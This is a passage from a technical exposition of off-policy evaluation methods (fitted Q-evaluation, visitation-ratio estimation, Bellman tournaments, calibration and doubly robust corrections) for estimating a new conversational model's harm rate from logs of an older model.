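Each share refers to one situation and action, and the target policy chooses the action in both the openings and the next turns. This update leaves only the true ratio unchanged. In the two-state conversation, the ratio for engaged turns starts at 1, rises to 1.56, 2.02 and 2.38 in the first three rounds, and reaches 3.5 after ten, approaching the true value of 3.75.

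With text, nobody can compute these shares, so each round needs a fitted approximation. Van der Laan and Kallus write a candidate ratio as e^h divided by the log's average of e^h, where h is any function from a chosen class. This keeps the ratio positive with an average of 1. They measure the distance from a ratio u to a ratio v by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(u‖v) = E[ u log(u/v) ]

which is zero only when the two agree. The best candidate is the one with the smallest divergence from the exact update. Only the average of log v, weighted by u, depends on the candidate. When u is the exact update, this is an average over a mixture of openings and next turns, and both are in the log. The analyst can therefore find the closest candidate without ever computing the update itself.

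1. Set ω̂₀ = 1 for every logged turn, and sample a reply A′ from the target policy in each logged next context.
2. Find the h that minimises log(average of e^h(S, A)) − (1−γ) × average of h(S₀, A₀) − γ × average of h(S′, A′), where the last average weights each turn by ω̂ₖ(S, A).
3. Set ω̂ₖ₊₁ to e^h divided by its average over the log.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The procedure uses no harm labels, so an analyst can fit the ratio before a grader has labelled any replies and reuse it for every kind of harm. Standard learners such as boosted trees or neural networks can do step 2.

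Each exact update brings a candidate ratio closer to the true one. When the update is applied to any two ratios, the resulting distributions share the same openings, which make up a fraction 1−γ of each, so they can differ only in the remaining fraction γ. Within that fraction, both have passed through the same random step from one turn to the next, which cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence after the update is therefore at most γ times what it was before. This bound applies to a candidate and the true ratio because the update leaves the true ratio unchanged.

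**Why the fit does not undo the progress.** Suppose the true ratio is in the class and the class of functions h is convex. A Pythagorean inequality then holds:

D(update‖truth) ≥ D(update‖fit) + D(fit‖truth)

The fitted ratio is at least as close to the true ratio as the exact update was. Each round reduces the divergence by a factor of γ, even when the intermediate updates lie far outside the class. In fitted Q-evaluation, the regression and the Bellman contraction use different measures of distance. Here both steps use the same divergence, and the class only needs to contain the true ratio. If it doesn't, the error settles at a level that depends on the best approximation in the class.

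The method still requires coverage, meaning that the log must contain the openings and next turns that the target policy produces. The true ratio must also be positive wherever the log has data, because the method uses its logarithm. A target model with top-p sampling would violate this because it gives probability zero to some replies in the old model's log, so the analyst would have to remove those turns first. Van der Laan and Kallus add that the ratio may be harder to estimate than Q when situations are high-dimensional or policies are nearly deterministic. For logs with gaps in coverage, they offer a variant that stops counting at the first uncovered turn.

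Their simulations support the convergence theory but do not show that the method always gives the most accurate estimate of the harm rate. In a problem with two continuous variables and 10,000 transitions, all methods used a function class that contained the true ratio. The fitted method had the smallest error in the ratio, but when they used each ratio to reweight the rewards directly, the error in the final value was 0.319 for minimax weight learning, 0.428 for the fitted method and 0.543 for DualDICE.

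### Using the ratio to stabilise Q

Once the analyst has estimated the ratio, the regression in step 3 of fitted Q-evaluation should minimise the average of ω̂(Sᵢ, Aᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ, Aᵢ))², which weights the logged turns to match how often the target policy would visit them. The targets Yᵢ stay the same.

With the true ratio, this restores stability. Let d be the target policy's discounted distribution over situations. It is a mixture of opening situations, with weight 1−γ, and the situations one turn after d, with weight γ, so a situation is at most 1/γ times as common one turn after d as it is in d. If two candidate functions have an average squared gap of g over d, their average squared gap one turn later is therefore at most g/γ. The Bellman update multiplies gaps by γ, and so squared gaps by γ², which leaves at most γg. The root-mean-square gap is thus multiplied by at most √γ, and a regression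 with the same weights cannot widen it if the function class is convex. In the θ example, the bound is √0.95 ≈ 0.975 and the actual factor is 0.954.

Van der Laan and Kallus give two examples in which ordinary fitted Q-evaluation diverges even though the true value function is in the function class. The first has seven states, one of which the target policy visits about 16 times as often as it appears in the log. Each round multiplies the error by 2.103 without weights and by 0.801 with them. The second is a two-variable problem, where the factors are 1.22 and 0.68. With 10,000 transitions from the second problem, the error was about 42,000 without weights, 0.052 with them, and 0.025 for a minimax method for Q.

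These examples are built to make the unweighted method fail, so a pole-balancing task gives a better idea of the gain when it doesn't fail. Van der Laan and Kallus ran the method with and without reweighting by a fitted ratio on 50 logs of 25,000 transitions each, with γ = 0.98. Reweighting lowered the average error from 6.000 to 5.148 (14%) and helped in 44 of the logs. The logs covered the target policy fairly well, with a median effective sample size of 76% of the log.

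The weights don't have to be very accurate, because their error matters only in combination with the part of the Bellman update that the class can't represent. If the class is complete, that part is zero and any reasonable weights work. If the class merely contains the true Q, the effect of the weight error can shrink faster than the error itself. An analyst can raise the ratio to a power below 1 to shrink extreme weights, which reduces noise but gives up some stability. The proofs require a convex class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size.

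### Choosing among fitted models

An analyst usually has dozens of versions of Q̂ from different networks, learning rates and numbers of rounds. Running the target policy would show which is best, but the evaluation is meant to avoid running it. Comparing average squared temporal-difference residuals on held-out turns instead can favour a wrong model.

Suppose the first turn of a conversation is never harmful. The second turn, which ends the conversation, is equally likely to be dangerous, meaning it always causes harm, or safe, meaning it never does. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.45 for the first turn, 1 for a dangerous second turn and 0 for a safe one. The average squared residual of these true values is 0.101, because the type of second turn can't be predicted from the first. A model that predicts 0.45, 0.78 and 0.22 has a lower average squared residual, 0.056, because its two second-turn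 values are closer together and so the next prediction varies less.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, from October 2026, avoids squaring the residual. It compares candidates in pairs, using D = Q̂ᵢ − Q̂ⱼ as a test function for candidate i:

score(i, j) = |average of D × residualᵢ| − ¼ |average of D × (D − γD′)|

where D′ is the average of D over the target policy's replies in the next context. The procedure chooses the candidate whose highest score against any rival is lowest. If rival j is close to the truth, D is close to candidate i's own error, and the residual of a bad candidate is correlated with that error. The subtracted term stops a very poor rival from making a good candidate look bad. In the two-turn example, the wrong model scores 0.018 against the true values, which score at most 0 against anything, so the procedure picks the truth.

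This version needs the log and the target policy's dynamics to be compatible enough for a candidate's error to show up in its residuals. A weighted version drops this condition but requires a visitation ratio. A similar tournament selects that ratio by testing candidates against the balance identity, with the logarithm of ω̂ₐ/ω̂_b as the test function. The paper recommends first discarding ratios whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the log, then tempering the winner by raising it to the power 1/T. With T = 5, a weight of 66 becomes 2.3 before rescaling. Such heavy tempering is tolerable when the weights only help to choose between models, but in the one-step correction it would distort ω̂ and bring back bias whenever Q̂ is wrong.

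On 60 simulated settings of Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, choosing models with the unweighted tournament gave an average error of 1.78, compared with 6.75 for squared residuals and 2.46 and 3.09 for two versions of the closest earlier method. With poor coverage, the tournament's error rose to 5.26, and only its weighted version had a lower error, at 5.25. On DeepOPE, a harder benchmark with four simulated robots, errors were about 0.6 for the tournaments and the earlier method and 0.73 for squared residuals, where 1 is the gap between the best and worst reference policies. Avoiding squared residuals helped on both benchmarks, but any selection rule is limited by the quality of the candidate models.

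### Checking and repairing predicted harm

A fitted value function may rank situations correctly but predict the wrong amount of harm for them, for example if training stopped after too few rounds. An analyst can test for this without waiting for long-run outcomes. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group situations by predicted harm v(S). In each group, the average prediction should equal the average of H + γv(S′) under the target policy. The one-response doubly robust formula adjusts these averages for the difference between the logged replies and the target policy's replies.

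The faulty model of the two-state conversation predicts 0.444 for ordinary turns and 0.669 for sensitive ones. The average of H + γv(S′) matches the prediction for ordinary turns but is 0.682 for sensitive turns, so the model is wrong. To correct it, the analyst replaces each group's prediction with that group's average, recomputes the averages using the new predictions, and repeats until the predictions stop changing. They end at the true values, 0.571 and 0.860.

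With real data, the groups are bins of similar predictions. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend choosing the bins once with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve, and then keeping them fixed. The repair fits a function of a single number, so it doesn't require completeness or a function class that contains the true values.

Calibration worked only because the faulty model gave the two kinds of turn different predictions. It can correct the scale of the predictions, but it cannot separate situations to which the model gives the same prediction. For example, a model that predicts 0.24 for every turn is perfectly calibrated over the same log, since the average immediate harm is 0.0024 and 0.0024 + 0.99 × 0.24 = 0.24. Yet its plug-in estimate is 0.0024, less than half the true rate.

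The gain in accuracy is therefore largest when the main error is one of scale. In simulations where training stopped early, the repair cut the mean squared error of the predictions by about 20%. On Hopper, with a better-trained Q̂, it cut the calibration error by about 22% but the error in the policy's estimated value by only 2.2%.

### Splitting the log

Choosing and calibrating models add stages to cross-fitting, and each stage can overfit. One workable scheme divides the conversations into five parts. Each rotation uses three parts to fit the ratio and the candidate Q functions, one to choose and calibrate the models, and one to compute the correction. All turns of a conversation stay in the same part, as in ordinary cross-fitting. Van der Laan and Kallus also split the data by whole trajectories in their Hopper calibration test. If harm can build up across a user's sessions, all of that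 user's conversations belong in the same part.

| Method | What it assumes, besides coverage | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The class is Bellman complete, or the log resembles the target policy's visits | Predictions keep growing or exceed 1/(1−γ), which clipping can hide; they may also settle on a wrong answer |
| Minimax ratio estimation | The class contains the true ratio, and the test functions can detect every wrong candidate | The ratio changes with the test class, or fails to balance functions left out of the fit |
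| Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation | The class contains the true ratio, which is positive wherever there are data | Held-out turns don't balance, or a few turns have most of the weight |
| Weighted fitted Q-evaluation | The class contains the true Q, and the ratio is roughly right | The estimate moves a lot when the analyst tempers the weights |
| Bellman tournament | At least one candidate is good; the unweighted version also needs errors to show up in the residuals | Even the winner has a high score against some rival, or different held-out parts pick very different models |
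| Bellman calibration | The predictions already separate situations by risk | Calibration error is near zero, but the one-step correction is still large |

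## When the uncorrected estimate is already as good

The one-step correction is easy to compute once Q and the visitation ratio are fitted. Some fitting procedures already make this adjustment, so the correction is exactly zero for any log.

### Why the correction can be zero

Suppose Q̂ is a weighted sum of features φ₁, …, φ_d, which are known functions of the situation and action. A table of predictions is the special case with one feature per situation and action, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Let Rᵢ be the temporal-difference residual of logged turn i, Hᵢ + γV̂(S′ᵢ) − Q̂(Sᵢ, Aᵢ). If fitted Q-evaluation uses ordinary least squares and its rounds converge, then for every feature φⱼ

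(1/n) Σᵢ φⱼ(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) Rᵢ = 0

Otherwise the next regression could lower its squared error by changing the coefficient of φⱼ, and the rounds would not have converged. An older method, least-squares temporal-difference learning for Q (LSTDQ), solves these d equations directly and gives the same Q̂.

Now suppose the estimated ratio is a weighted sum of the same features, ω̂ = α₁φ₁ + … + α_dφ_d. The correction is then

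(1/n) Σᵢ ω̂(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) Rᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼ × (1/n) Σᵢ φⱼ(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) Rᵢ = 0

The coefficients αⱼ can take any values, so the correction is zero for an accurate ratio and for a useless one.

A similar argument starts from the ratio. If ω̂ satisfies the balance identity on the log for every feature, the plug-in estimate equals the average of ω̂(S, A)(Q̂(S, A) − γV̂(S′)). Adding the correction cancels every term in Q̂ and leaves the average of ω̂(S, A)H. An analyst who fits both functions with the same features on the same turns therefore gets the same number from the plug-in, weighted and doubly robust estimates. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2019) shows this for two minimax methods, one for Q and one for the ratio, which both give the LSTDQ estimate when a single linear class supplies the candidates and the test functions.

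None of this depends on the horizon. With γ = 0, the equations are those of ordinary regression, and the correction is zero whenever the one-reply weight is a sum of the regression's features. Unpenalized logistic regression, a common choice for harm labels, satisfies the same equations. In the one-response example, about 200 of 10,000 records were compliant answers to sensitive requests, and about 20 of those were harmful. A table fitted to such a log predicts 0.10 for these answers. Its errors are 0.9 on the 20 harmful records and −0.1 on the other 180, so they sum to zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by the weight of 3. The correction helped in that example only because the model predicted 0.05 for replies that were harmful 10% of the time in the log.

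The correction can be zero even when the estimate is wrong. In the two-state conversation, suppose the features record whether a turn is ordinary or sensitive but not whether the policy engaged. In a long log, Q̂ converges to 0.235 for ordinary turns and 0.354 for sensitive ones, so the plug-in estimate is 0.00235. This is the old policy's discounted harm rate, because features that omit the reply don't distinguish the two policies. A ratio built from the same features gives a zero correction, even if it has the right value for sensitive turns (2.38). The full ratio, which also distinguishes engaging from deflecting, gives a correction of 0.00336, which brings the estimate to the true rate of 0.00571.

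Common departures from plain least squares leave a small correction. With a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error, the correction is (λ/n) Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ, where the βⱼ are the coefficients of Q̂. Stopping after K rounds leaves

γ × average of ω̂(S, A) × (V̂_K(S′) − V̂_{K−1}(S′))

If ω̂ also satisfies the balance identity on the log, this amount is exactly the harm that the missing rounds would have added.

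### The weights inside a regression

Linear fitted Q-evaluation is itself a form of weighting. Let φ(s, a) be the list of features as a vector, φ̄₀ its average over the opening contexts and the target policy's first replies, and φ̄(s′) its average over the target policy's replies in context s′. Solving the d equations and inserting the result into the plug-in formula gives

plug-in = (1/n) Σᵢ ω̂(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) Hᵢ, with ω̂(s, a) = (1 − γ) φ̄₀ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(s, a)

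where M is the average of φ(S, A)(φ(S, A) − γφ̄(S′))ᵀ over the log. These weights do not depend on the harm labels. An analyst who never meant to estimate a ratio can still compute them, check their effective sample size, and look for negative ones, which mean that the regression is extrapolating.

Duan and Wang (2020) derive the fixed-horizon version in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*. They also prove that it gives the same estimate as fitting an explicit model that predicts the next turn's features from the current turn's, then running the target policy forward in that model. The fitted transition rule need not be a valid probability distribution. When the states can be listed in a table, *Marginalized Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* points out that reweighting by estimated visit shares at each turn is identical to the direct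 plug-in estimate.

The equivalence explains how a plug-in estimate can be efficient. Uehara and colleagues prove that, over an infinite horizon, a plug-in estimate from a table is approximately normal in large samples and reaches the efficiency bound, provided the influence of early turns fades exponentially. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the variance for a fixed number of turns as a sum over turns, where each term is the squared visitation ratio times the variance of the total of immediate and predicted future harm. The estimate's precision therefore depends on the ratio, even though the estimate is calculated without it. In the two-state conversation, the table and the doubly robust estimate both need about 57,000 turns to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true rate.

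With fewer features, the two policies need to match in fewer respects. Duan and Wang bound the error over T turns by a constant times T²√(M_φ/N), plus terms that shrink faster as the number of logged turns, N, grows. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. M_φ is the largest value of E_target[f]²/E_log[f²] over functions f built from the features. With the discounted shares from the two-state conversation, M_φ is 1 for a single constant feature, 1.08 for features that record the kind of turn, and 1.16 for the full table. But the bound assumes that the function class is Bellman complete and can represent immediate harm. The two smaller feature sets don't meet this requirement, and with either one the estimate equals the old policy's harm rate.

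### What changes under cross-fitting

The proof that the correction is zero requires the fit and the correction to use the same turns. Suppose the analyst instead splits the 10,000 one-response records into five parts, each with 40 compliant answers to sensitive requests, and holds out one part in which 5 of the 40 are harmful. The other four parts have 15 harmful replies among 160, so the harm rate fitted to them is 0.094. The plug-in estimate from those four parts is 0.06 × 0.094 = 0.0056, and the correction from the held-out part is 0.02 × 3 × (0.125 − 0.094) = 0.0019. They add up to 0.0075, the same estimate the held-out part would give alone. When each part is held out in turn and the results are averaged, the doubly robust estimate is 0.06 × 20/200 = 0.006, which equals the plug-in estimate from the whole log.

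Over a long horizon, the corrected and uncorrected estimates agree approximately. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) shows that a cross-fitted estimate differs from an efficient one by a negligible random error plus the product of the two functions' errors. If that product shrinks faster than 1/√n, the corrected estimate has the same limiting variance as the plug-in estimate from a table, and the gap between them becomes small compared with their standard errors.

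Rarely logged actions are an exception, even for a single response. Suppose the old model gives some category of reply once in 10,000 responses, the new model gives it 5% of the time, and a fifth of these replies are harmful. They contribute 0.01 to the new harm rate. The category has about a 10% chance of appearing in a log of 1,000 records. If a table predicts no harm for categories it has never seen, the category adds only about 0.001 to the plug-in estimate on average. A doubly robust estimate from the same records has the same bias, because its correction is zero. Cross-fitting with the recorded probabilities removes the bias, because a reply found only in the held-out part gets a weight of 500. The estimate is then right on average, but about nine logs in ten still contain no such reply.

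Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, study the case of k fixed actions and no context. Knowing the logging policy helps in small samples but not in large ones, where the plug-in estimate is already efficient. An estimator that uses the plug-in for some actions and weighting for the rest comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case error at every sample size. If the analyst knows only the smallest logging probability, the plug-in estimate is suboptimal when that probability is far below (log k)/n, where n is the number of records. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 records, the threshold is about 0.0007, so an action at the threshold would be expected to appear about seven times in the logs.

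### Why an average is easier to estimate than a function

Tables are unusual because they have a fixed number of entries. When Q is a smooth function of continuous inputs, no estimate of Q can reach the root-n rate in general, but the harm rate computed from such an estimate sometimes can.

Much of the error in a fitted function is local noise that averages out. Suppose 10,000 records are split evenly among 100 categories, the harm rate is 5% in each category, and the target policy visits the categories equally. The estimate for one category has a standard error of 0.022, but the average over all categories has a standard error of 0.0022. Using 1,000 categories instead raises the standard error for one category to 0.069 but leaves the standard error of the average unchanged.

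Approximation error does not average out in this way. If a category mixes dangerous and harmless replies, and the new policy favours the dangerous ones, more data will not help. For a single response, let q* and w* be the best approximations to q and w that the features allow, averaged over the log. The leftover q − q* is uncorrelated with every feature, in the sense that their product averages zero, so it is also uncorrelated with w*. The large-sample bias of the plug-in estimate is therefore

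E[w(q* − q)] = E[(w − w*)(q* − q)]

This is a product of two errors, as in the doubly robust estimate. If the root-mean-square approximation errors are 0.02 for harm and 0.1 for the weight, the bias is at most 0.002. The bias is small if the features can represent the weight, even though the analyst has not estimated it.

The averaging argument does not apply to the predicted harm for one particular user or situation. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) criticises plug-in methods for passing errors in the fitted functions directly into the result. It estimates the individual value Q(s, a), and errors at other state-action pairs cannot offset an error at (s, a).

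### Smooth value functions over a fixed horizon

*A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (Wang, Qi and Wong, 2024) works out when the averaging argument also holds for sequences. The data are n independent conversations of T turns, with a finite set of actions and rules that may change from turn to turn. The analyst works backwards from the last turn and fits a separate Q for each turn, using L basis functions, such as splines, for each action. The estimate is the plug-in value of the first turn's Q, with no fitted ratio or correction.

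The main assumptions are:

- Bellman completeness: a class of smooth functions satisfies this if immediate harm and the chances of each next state vary smoothly with the current state.
- Coverage at every turn: states lie in a bounded region, and the log's density of states and actions stays between two positive limits.
- Smoothness: L basis functions approximate Q to within L^(−β), where β is the number of derivatives divided by the number of state dimensions. β must be above 1/2.

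The table gives their bounds on the error in total harm over T turns, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last row assumes that Q and the ratio are equally smooth and uses the best L for predicting Q.

| What the basis can represent | Leading error | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Q exactly, with a fixed number of features | T^1.5/√n | T³/n |
| Q and the ratio exactly, with a fixed number of features | T/√n | T³/n |
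| Smooth Q, with L growing | T^1.5/√n | T²L^(−β) + T³L/n |
| Smooth Q and smooth ratio, with L growing | T/√n | T³n^(−2β/(1+2β)) |

For a fixed T, the estimate in the third row reaches the root-n rate if β is above 1. If β is between 1/2 and 1, its error shrinks like n^(−β/2), which is faster than the error in Q shrinks, n^(−β/(1+2β)). At β = 0.8 and n = 10,000, these rates are 0.025 and 0.059. If the ratio is also smooth, β above 1/2 is enough for the root-n rate.

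The improvement from T^1.5 to T arises because the residuals' total variance is smaller than their individual sizes suggest. Each residual can be as large as all the harm still to come, which is of order T, so by size alone the variances of T residuals could add up to order T³. If the basis can represent the ratio, the regression weights the residuals almost as the true ratio would. Under the target policy, their variances add up to no more than the variance of total harm in a conversation, which is at most of order T². Reweighting the logged data multiplies this bound by at most the largest ratio.

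Dividing by T puts the result on the scale of harm per turn. The leading error is then √(T/n) without a smooth ratio and 1/√n with one. Going from 20 to 200 turns multiplies √(T/n) by about 3.2 and leaves 1/√n unchanged. The T³ terms become T² terms, which grow a hundredfold over the same range.

These other terms severely limit the result for long conversations. In the last row, T/√n is the larger term only if T is below about n^((2β−1)/(4+8β)). With 10,000 conversations, that limit is about 4 turns for β = 2 and 10 turns even for an infinitely smooth Q. Constants could change these limits a lot, and the bounds may be loose, but the bounds do not guarantee root-n accuracy for 200-turn conversations with a log of 10,000.

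The paper's simulations are more encouraging. They used one continuous state variable, two actions, 200 to 2,000 trajectories (n) and 20 to 200 steps (T). The error grew roughly linearly with T, especially when T was small relative to n. In the main case, the target and logging policies were identical, so it tests the effect of the horizon without policy mismatch.

### Smooth value functions over an infinite horizon

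When the rules stay the same over time, the analyst can pool all N = nT turns to fit one Q. *Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-Horizon Settings* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by solving the LSTDQ equations with L splines or wavelets for each action. The paper proves that the plug-in estimate is approximately normal, with an error of order 1/√N, as long as either the number of conversations or their length grows. Its motivating data on type 1 diabetes cover six patients for eight weeks, so methods that treat each trajectory as one record would have only six records.

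Shi and colleagues argue against the doubly robust alternative because the visitation ratio is hard to learn and a fitted ratio is hard to check against the true one. Their method needs neither the ratio nor the logging probabilities. They fit Q instead of the state value V because V can jump where a deterministic policy switches actions, while Q is smooth if immediate harm and the transition densities are smooth.

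The uncorrected estimate is this good only if Q is smooth enough. Ignoring logarithms, L must be well below √N to control noise and well above N^(1/(2β)) to make the approximation error negligible. Both are possible only if β is above 1, meaning Q has more derivatives than the state has dimensions. With a million turns and β = 2, L must lie between about 32 and 1,000.

Shi and colleagues also need a condition that keeps the LSTDQ equations solvable, and they verify it in a narrow case. The target policy is deterministic, the states begin in their long-run distribution, and the logging policy follows the target except on a fraction ε of turns, when it chooses at random. The condition then holds if ε is at most 1 − γ², which is 9.8% at γ = 0.95 and 2.0% at γ = 0.99.

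Chen and Qi (2022), in *On Well-posedness and Minimax Optimal Rates of Nonparametric Q-function Estimation*, describe this kind of condition as essentially a requirement that γ be close to zero, and show that the convergence rate for Q does not need it. Their central result is a bound on how far an error in the Bellman equation can spread:

error in Q̂ ≤ [1/(1−γ)] × √(p_max/p_min) × average Bellman error

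Both errors are root-mean-square averages over the log. p_min is a lower bound on the log's density of situations and actions, and p_max is an upper bound on both that density and the density of the target policy's next situation and action. The factor is finite for every γ below 1, so Q can be learned at the same rate as an ordinary regression function, N^(−β/(1+2β)). But the factor can still be large, for example 1,000 when γ = 0.99 and p_max/p_min = 100.

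Chen and Qi suggest that their result should weaken the conditions needed for the plug-in estimate to be approximately normal, but they leave the details to later work. Both papers still need a function class that approximates Q well under the Bellman update. Van der Laan and Kallus's weighted fitted Q-evaluation removes this completeness requirement, but it again requires estimating a visitation ratio.

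### What neural networks and boosted trees do not guarantee

The exact identity depends on how the model is trained. If a network is trained to a minimum without a penalty, the product of its residuals and each output of its last hidden layer averages zero. Weight decay and early stopping break this equality. Boosted trees usually shrink each tree's contribution and stop early, which leaves errors that may correlate with the ratio. Even when training fully converges, a ratio from a separate network need not be a linear combination of the first network's features.

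The rate results fail to carry over for a different reason. Their proofs rely on linear regression being a projection, which turned the approximation bias into a product of two errors. Wang and colleagues list the published error bounds for deep networks, all of which shrink more slowly than the root-n rate. One is of order T²n^(−α/(2α+d)), where α measures smoothness and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. With α = 2 and d = 10, it shrinks like n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many conversations. Networks may do better than these upper bounds, but the bounds do not justify a standard confidence interval for the uncorrected estimate.

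Tuning for prediction can also make the plug-in estimate worse. When the ratio is not smooth, Wang and colleagues' estimate needs more basis functions than predicting Q does, because approximation error does not average out. At n = 10,000 and β = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best number is about 6 for predicting Q and about 22 for estimating the harm rate. Cross-validation on prediction error tends to select a number near 6. A network or boosted model tuned the same way may be too smooth for estimating the harm rate, and it has no equivalent of L to adjust.

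High dimension is a problem for both the uncorrected and the doubly robust estimate. For a conversation summary of 4,096 numbers, β above 1/2 means more than 2,048 derivatives. If Q and the ratio are equally smooth, a doubly robust estimate with optimally fitted functions meets its product condition at the same threshold. The uncorrected estimate therefore still needs a simple pattern in the data.

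### Evidence from benchmarks

Fitted Q-evaluation became popular partly because it did well in experiments. Wang and colleagues cite *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Voloshin and colleagues (2019), and *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Fu and colleagues (2021), as evidence of its empirical success. Both benchmark studies came out before Wang and colleagues showed that the method can reach the root-n rate when Q is smooth.

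Uehara and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, fitting the functions with networks that had two hidden layers. Plugging in a Q fitted by their minimax method gave the lowest error overall, ahead of three methods that reweight the rewards by an estimated ratio. They did not test the doubly robust combination, so the comparison does not show whether adding a correction would help.

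Thomas and Brunskill's older simulations compared the corrected and uncorrected estimates, and the uncorrected one did better only when its model was accurate. Control tasks such as CartPole favour the uncorrected estimate because, unlike in logs of conversations with real users, a few numbers describe the whole state and the next state follows almost exactly from the current one.

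## When the correction improves the estimate

Errors from regression on fixed features can average out, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks or boosted trees. With these models, the plug-in bias can be as large as the typical error in the fitted model, and the correction replaces that bias with a product of two errors. Whether this helps depends on how fast the errors shrink, how much noise the correction adds and how long the horizon is.

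### Rates at a million records

The table below assumes a single response and one million independent records. It sets every constant to 1, so only the comparisons between columns matter. The last column gives the chance that the interval within 1.96 standard errors of the corrected estimate contains the true rate if the bias is as large as the product allows.

| Both errors shrink like | Plug-in bias | Bias after correction | Sampling error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
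|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−0.3) | 0.016 | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 94% |
| n^(−0.25) | 0.032 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 83% |
| n^(−0.2) | 0.063 | 0.0040 | 0.001 | 2% |
| n^(−0.1) | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0% |

At a rate of n^(−0.2), the correction removes about 94% of the bias, so it is well worth using for a point estimate. The interval is nearly useless, though, and gets worse with more data, because its width shrinks like n^(−0.5) while the remaining bias shrinks only like n^(−0.4). Coverage falls from about 29% at 10,000 records to 2% at a million.

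If the ratio stays off by 0.3 however large the log is, and the error in Q̂ shrinks like n^(−0.3), the bias at a million records is 0.3 × 0.016, or about 0.005. That is a third of the plug-in bias and five times the sampling error. Kallus and Uehara prove that the estimate's error shrinks at the root-n rate if one function's error does, even if the other function converges to the wrong limit. Recorded reply probabilities easily meet this condition for a single response. For the state part of the visitation ratio, a root-n error generally requires a correct model with a fixed number of parameters.

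### The noise that the correction adds

In the two-state conversation, the faulty model's plug-in estimate is 0.00127 too low. If the analyst holds the model fixed, the estimate has no sampling noise, because every conversation opens the same way. Correcting it with the true ratio removes the bias but adds a standard error of √(0.0183/n), which equals 0.00127 at about 11,000 logged turns. With fewer turns, the uncorrected estimate has the lower root-mean-square error, but with a million turns, the correction cuts that error from 0.00127 to 0.00014.

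In a small log, a slightly wrong ratio can give a better estimate than the correct one. If the ratio for sensitive turns is 20% too small, the correction leaves a bias of 0.00025, but the smaller weights add less noise, and the correction starts to improve the estimate at about 7,800 turns.

The plug-in bias is the average expected residual weighted by the true ratio, and the bias left after the correction is the same average weighted by the error in the estimated ratio. If the expected residuals all have the same sign, the correction is sure to reduce the bias as long as the estimated ratio lies between zero and twice the true one wherever those residuals are nonzero. If the signs differ, residuals that cancel when weighted by the true ratio may not cancel when weighted by the estimated one, so the correction can introduce a bias that the plug-in estimate did not have.

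When the model of Q is right, there is no bias to remove. Kallus and Uehara show that if Q belongs to a known parametric family and the analyst fits it efficiently, the plug-in estimate's large-sample variance is no higher than the efficiency bound. It may be lower because the bound applies to estimators that remain valid without the parametric assumption. The advantage disappears if the family is wrong, as it usually will be for a model of how users respond to a new assistant.

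### How a long horizon changes the comparison

Suppose the error in Q̂ still shrinks like n^(−0.3) as a share of Q's possible range. That range is 1/(1−γ), so the absolute error is 1.6 at γ = 0.99 with a million records. The plug-in bias stays at 0.016 because it is multiplied by 1−γ, but the correction has no such factor. Multiplying 1.6 by a ratio error of 0.016 gives a bias of 0.025, which is a hundred times the one-response figure and larger than the plug-in bias.

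At these rates, the product is below the sampling error of 0.001 only for effective horizons up to about 4 turns, and below the plug-in bias only up to about 63 turns. The product condition still holds in the limit, because the horizon is a constant and n^(−0.6) shrinks faster than n^(−0.5). But at γ = 0.99, the product would not fall below n^(−0.5) until the log had 10²⁰ records. Sampling error can also grow with the horizon, roughly like its square root if the largest ratio stays fixed, but the product would still not fall below it until the log had 10¹⁰ records.

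The ratio may also become harder to estimate at longer horizons. Van der Laan and Kallus varied the discount factor in a simulation with 5,000 transitions and 500 repetitions. The error of estimates based on the ratio alone grew roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, while estimates based on Q were less sensitive. However, they chose a new reward for each discount factor to keep Q the same, which removed the growth in Q that causes the problem here.

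Using the ratio to stabilise fitted Q-evaluation further links the two errors. Van der Laan and Kallus bound the bias when the same fitted ratio weights the regressions and the correction. If the model class contains the true Q but is not Bellman complete, the bound is proportional to the square of the ratio's error, divided by 1−√γ. An accurate ratio therefore improves both the Q estimate and the correction, but a poor one can make both inaccurate, and double robustness offers little protection in that case.

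### When the residual is much smaller than the error in Q

These figures are worst cases because the bias depends on the expected residual, which can be far smaller than the error in Q̂. Write e(s, a) for that error, Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a). The true Q has an expected residual of zero everywhere, so the expected residual of Q̂ is

δ(s, a) = γ E[e(S′, A′) | s, a] − e(s, a), with A′ drawn from the target policy

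Suppose the average error in Q̂ one turn later is ρ times the current error, e. Then δ = −(1 − γρ)e, so an error that persists from turn to turn mostly cancels. The table uses γ = 0.99, an error in Q̂ of 1.6 and a ratio error of 0.016.

| Share of the error that persists (ρ) | Size of the residual | Residual × ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.00025 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.0027 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.025 |
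| −1 | 3.2 | 0.050 |

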